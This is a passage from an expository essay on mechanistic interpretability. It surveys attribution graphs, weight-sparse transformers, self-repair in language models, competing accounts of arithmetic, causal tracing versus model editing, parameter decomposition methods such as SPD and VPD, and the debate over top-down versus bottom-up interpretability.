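Most of these circuits have whole heads and MLPs as nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., Anthropic, March 2025) introduced a method that uses features instead. It replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLPs at that layer and later ones will add to it.

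For each prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their actual values. The effect of one active feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, so they can graph all these effects. They add an error term wherever the transcoder misses part of an MLP's output, which makes the graph reproduce the model's answer exactly on that prompt. They then remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

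*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This intervention was made on the original model, so it is better evidence than the graph alone.

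The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they do not show how well the method works on a typical prompt. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of about 22%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, replacing the MLPs without error terms preserved the most likely next token only about half the time. Error terms make each graph's totals match the original model's, but they represent unexplained computation.

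Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot show why a head attended to one word and not another. In the names circuit, that choice was most of the mechanism. The nodes have the problems of learned dictionaries, including features that differ between training runs.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network that has to use small circuits, instead of looking for them in an ordinary network. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

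They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. At the same level of general performance, circuits were about 16 times smaller, on average, in the sparse models than in ordinary models.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has so few parts that a person can follow every connection.

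Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also found it hard to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Their sparse models are far smaller and weaker than the language models in general use.

It is also uncertain what the sparse models reveal about ordinary ones. They show that a transformer can perform these tasks with a few readable parts. But the clock and pizza networks show that even a modest change in design can lead to a different algorithm for the same task. Forcing almost every weight to zero is a drastic change, so an ordinary model might use a different algorithm to close strings.

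Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and connected the two with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. Changing an interpretable part of the sparse model had some of the expected effects in the ordinary model, though they call these results preliminary. Flexible bridges would raise the same difficulty as flexible alignment maps, because a complex enough translation can connect almost any two systems. Fitting the bridges to an untrained network as well would show how much of the agreement comes from the translation.

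## Computations spread across the network

A circuit is easiest to study if the rest of the network has little influence on it. Herbert Simon described this condition in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out much faster within a room than between rooms, so one can study each room on its own over a short period and needs only the rooms' average temperatures over a long one.

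### Well-defined parts without a location

The two tables below each describe a system of four components. Each entry shows how strongly the component in that column affects the component in that row.

| System A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **3** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **4** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 |

| System B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
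|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **2** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **3** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **4** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.9. If we study components 1 and 2 separately from 3 and 4, we ignore 11% of the interaction in system A but 67% in system B. No other pairing of the components in B ignores less.

System B still has well-defined parts if a part doesn't have to be a group of components. Suppose each component holds a number, and each step replaces it with the sum of the other numbers, weighted by the entries in its row. In B, each step multiplies the average of the four numbers by 0.9 and the difference between any two of them by −0.3. The average and the differences therefore never affect one another, although the average involves all four components. This clean split depends on the system being linear, and the nonlinear steps in a neural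 network usually prevent it.

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson distinguished two strategies scientists use to explain such systems. Decomposition divides an activity into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a physical component. In system B, decomposition succeeds but localisation fails. A part of a neural network could likewise be exact and still span many heads, neurons or layers.

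### When other components compensate

Ablation is the usual way to localise an operation, but removing one component may change how the others behave. The backup heads in the names circuit are an early example of this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave the model factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the intact model's preferred answer.

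In the researchers' examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after they disabled an earlier attention layer. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so training had not explicitly rewarded the model for coping with missing parts.

The other attention layers hardly changed, and McGrath and colleagues describe the model's layers as "relatively loosely coupled". This is some evidence for near-decomposability. But for most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the score by less than that layer had contributed directly, so ablation alone would understate the layer's role in the intact model.

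Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token, without passing through any later component. They define

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

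They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Some of the compensation did not come from a backup component at all. Before computing the scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head lowers this number to S′, and no later component responds, the score changes by

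(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if S/S′ is 1.02, the original score is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the score falls by 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. Every other contribution has grown by 2%, which makes more than half of the head's contribution seem to have been replaced. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

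A circuit that omits the backups can be correct about the intact model but incomplete. Removing several components together helps to reveal the omission. Hu and colleagues describe a similar test in mice, on a brain region that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, its activity did not recover before the animal had to move. The comparison showed that each side could restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have established.

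### Two accounts of arithmetic

Some computations are hard to localise because many components each contribute a little. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how language models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-J answer short arithmetic problems. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 150 and 180, and another those of answers ending in 8. Both patterns fit 158, 168 and 178, so the model needs further neurons to single out 158. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the relevant layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, but in Llama 3 8B that is still about 200 neurons per layer.

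Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a different account of some of the same models. They found that the models represent a number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The models add by combining rotations, as in the clock method for modular addition. For example, on the circle that repeats every 10 units, adding 26 and 57 gives 108°, three-tenths of the way round, so the sum ends in 3. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum is at 298.8°, which corresponds to 83. Neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so the circles with shorter periods help distinguish them.

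Both accounts can be right. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 3 implements a heuristic about last digits, but it could get that information from the circle that repeats every 10. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another computed its last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark explain how the numbers are arranged, while Nikankin and colleagues explain what individual neurons do with them. Examining the model's errors would be a simple way to compare the two accounts. A faulty rotation should cause related errors across many sums, whereas a missing heuristic should cause errors only on the sums it covers. For now, the circuit description seems correct but large, and the helix is a much shorter description than a list of neurons.

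### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a model stores facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model could no longer predict which city the building is in. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer, and changing the weights of one of those layers could replace the fact with a false one.

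In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results for GPT-J did not predict which layer to edit in the standard task of replacing a fact. They should have done so if tracing shows where a fact is stored. The researchers could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little effect, and some layers were easier to edit than others, whatever the fact. Across several versions of the task, the tracing results explained at most about 3 percentage points of additional variation in success.

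Layers in a transformer add their outputs to a shared residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override a fact stored in another. Suppose layer 6 raises the score for "Seattle" relative to "Paris" by 4 points, and layer 10 has no effect on either. If we edit layer 10 so that it lowers the difference by 8 points, the model will answer "Paris", although layer 6 still stores the fact. Tracing measures which activations carry the information in a normal run, while editing measures where a change can override it. The traced circuit may therefore be correct even if it isn't the best place to intervene.

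### More functions than neurons

Networks may also use superposition to compute with features, not only to store them. For example, a network can compute six functions with four neurons. Each of six inputs is −1, 0 or 1, and the network should output 1 for every input that is 1 and 0 for the rest. There are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so we can connect each input to a different pair. Each neuron adds its three inputs and applies a ReLU. To read out a function, the network adds the activations of its two neurons, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU.

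If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, that input's two neurons each output 1, so its function gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every other function uses at most one of these neurons and gives 0. The method works only when the inputs are sparse, because the network makes mistakes when several are active. For example, if two inputs that share no neuron are both 1, all four neurons output 1 and all six functions give 1.

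Each neuron in this network takes part in three functions, so removing it damages all three. A circuit made of whole neurons therefore could not isolate any one function. But each function has its own two input connections, and deleting them leaves the other five functions unchanged whenever the input they carry is zero.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to keep one skill in a trained network and prune away the components that other skills needed. Often, the skills were not confined to components that could be separated this way. Pruning followed by further training could still work better than training a small network to imitate the large one. The circuit identified for such a skill may still be correct, but the smallest set of components that contains it also contains parts of other skills.

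### Dividing up the weights

If neurons and heads are the wrong units, researchers can look for better ones in the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across several layers. If we write all the network's weights as one long vector, the part of the weights that stores this fact is also a vector, with nonzero entries in several layers. Parameter decomposition tries to write the weights as a sum of such vectors, called parameter components.

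Braun and colleagues require the components to add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible, meaning it involves few directions and few layers.

Suppose, for example, that a layer multiplies its two inputs by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix is the sum of two components, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the inputs are (1, 1), the output is (4, 4), which comes entirely from the first component. If the inputs are (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), which comes entirely from the second. Both components use all four positions in the matrix, but only one component contributes to the output for each of these inputs.

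The best way to split the matrix into components depends on the data as well as the weights. If the layer received only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), dividing the matrix into its two columns would be better.

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), stored a full copy of the network's weights for every component and required researchers to specify how many components each input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that avoids both problems. SPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads a single direction from the input and writes along a single direction in the output.

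A small additional network estimates each subcomponent's importance g for a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the network's output. Unimportant subcomponents can therefore shrink by any amount, in any combination, with little effect on the output. A second penalty keeps g low, so that a subcomponent counts as important only if the network's output depends on it.

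Testing many combinations matters because effects can cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's score by 5 points and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that the network uses neither. Removing each one separately shows that both are active.

### What parameter decomposition has recovered

SPD recovered the known structure of several toy models. In a toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, it used five of the 20 available subcomponents, one for each column of the weight matrix. In a harder test, a layer of 50 neurons approximated 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). SPD divided the layer's input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each connected to many neurons.

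SPD kept the weights leading out of the neurons as one large component involving 50 directions instead of splitting them by function, while APD had divided them into about 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because the researchers had chosen an unsuitable number of active components. Two methods with the same aims can therefore divide even a toy model into different parts.

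The researchers also spread the 50 neurons over two layers, and SPD again found the subcomponents that computed each function. However, each subcomponent is limited to one weight matrix, so someone has to group subcomponents from different layers into a complete component. This was easy in the toy model because the researchers knew which ones belonged together.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and it minimises

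L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The constants β set the weight of each term. The stochastic term penalises changes in the output when unimportant subcomponents shrink by random amounts, as in SPD. The adversarial term instead uses an optimiser to search for the amounts that change the output most. The importance term favours using few subcomponents on each input. The frequency term discourages subcomponents that are active on many inputs, because two unrelated mechanisms can share one rank-one matrix. The last term keeps the remainder small, where the remainder is the part of each weight matrix that the subcomponents do not cover.

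The model had four layers and 67 million weights. VPD divided its 24 matrices, not counting the ones that convert tokens to and from activations, into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Subcomponents in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, so the layers' functions were not divided by head. The researchers also used the decomposition to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts words for emotions.

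The decomposition is still only approximate. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when the researchers kept only the subcomponents with some importance, so the reduced model would typically give the correct token about 20% less probability. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 12% of its training.

The adversarial tests were more damaging. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original output and the new one was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but these parts can clearly have a large effect in combination. They also rarely grouped subcomponents into larger components, so their work provides little evidence about exact mechanisms that span several layers of a language model.

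Larger models have required a different approach. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations and train it to reproduce the output of a single weight matrix. They applied their method to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, but to only one in each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

They tested interpretability by giving a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same subcomponent, and asking it to find the odd one out. Its accuracy was 57% for their method on Qwen-3-8B and 22% for VPD, where chance is 20%. VPD's subcomponents were also no better than random ones for changing a chosen feature without affecting others.

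Cao and colleagues developed a competing method, and their comparison used VPD on one matrix at a time. Their method omits VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They thus reached larger models partly by relaxing the definition of a component. Tying components to activation features may also bring back the problems of learned dictionaries.

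Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanisms, rather than features, should be the basic units of networks. A feature would then be a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Adam Shai objected that researchers could define features by their role in circuits of activations and claim the same advantage. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition keeps most of the earlier ideas, but he expected it to make terms such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing. That will depend on whether its components are more stable than those of sparse autoencoders when researchers change the method's settings.

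### Does spreading rule out useful parts?

These findings seem to support a general argument against circuits:

1. Neural networks spread their computations over many components.
2. A system that does this has no small parts that are useful for explaining it.
3. Explanations in terms of circuits therefore fail.

Good evidence shows that networks spread many computations over neurons, heads and layers. Such networks may or may not have useful small parts that can be separated. The toy model with 100 functions and 50 neurons spreads each function over many neurons, yet researchers can still isolate each function's input weights. In a Hopfield network, by contrast, all memories share the same connections.

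A weaker version of the argument is more convincing, namely that a language model could have exact parts but too many for anyone to follow. The 205 subcomponents that VPD uses for an average token form about 21,000 pairs, any of which might interact, and the model it decomposes is tiny by current standards. Researchers can reduce the number by studying one behaviour at a time, but then they need to tell whether the parts they left out matter. The task is harder still when features are continuous or when the evidence fits more than one circuit.

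### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that AI researchers should study higher-level patterns in neural networks instead of tracing individual components. They compare these networks to the weather, living organisms and human minds, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists study weather patterns without following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

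Their main argument is that any short explanation of an advanced model must leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. The model's weights take up terabytes, and people can hold only a short explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a much simpler model should be able to do it too.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but a weaker one against a circuit for one behaviour, since we can explain how a model closes quotation marks without explaining how it adds. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour cannot rely on a circuit that accounts for most prompts but not the exceptions.

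Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from earlier interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, the company gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The saliency result is weak evidence about circuits because saliency maps don't describe a model's internal steps. The results for Chinchilla and sparse autoencoders are more relevant, although the essay predates the language-model results from parameter decomposition.

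They instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that how the components are organised matters more than the components themselves. But models would be just as resilient if each layer added only a little to the residual stream, or if backup components took over from the missing ones, and a circuit can describe both. Representation engineering doesn't require researchers to find every component, but they still have to show that the pattern they chose is the one the model uses.

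Simon's point about nearly decomposable systems also complicates the comparison with weather. In these systems, a simple high-level description works because the details inside each part hardly affect the other parts. The success of such a description can therefore be a sign that a system has parts, but a gas has a well-defined pressure without being divided into modules. If a direction for honesty predicts a model's behaviour, we cannot tell from that alone whether the model has a separable mechanism for honesty.

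### Partial descriptions and several levels

Some interpretability researchers accept much of the practical criticism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now prefer to pick a specific safety problem, try the simplest methods first and measure their progress. On this view, a partial circuit is useful if it helps with the task, even if much of the network remains unexplained. The names circuit, for example, helped predict which extra sentence would cause errors, although it left out what the MLPs do.

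A method that partly succeeds for one purpose may not work for another. Causal tracing may not identify an effective place to edit a model when a researcher wants to change a fact. Successful edits are also not enough to explain how the intact model recalls the fact, because an edit that works in a given layer does not show that the fact was stored there.

Philosophers have argued that researchers need not choose between a top-down and a bottom-up approach. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists explain organisms through mechanisms inside other mechanisms. One explanation of behaviour can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another shows how ion channels produce the firing. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real than the other. They therefore reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic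 interpretability is necessarily reductionist. A description of patterns across thousands of neurons can also be mechanistic if it identifies causes and how they are organised.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best level may depend on the purpose. Hu and colleagues likewise regard descriptions at different scales as compatible, but they treat each choice of unit as a hypothesis to be tested. If a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the wider population still carries the same information without it. They should also check whether a few neurons would be enough when the explanation seems to be a pattern across many.
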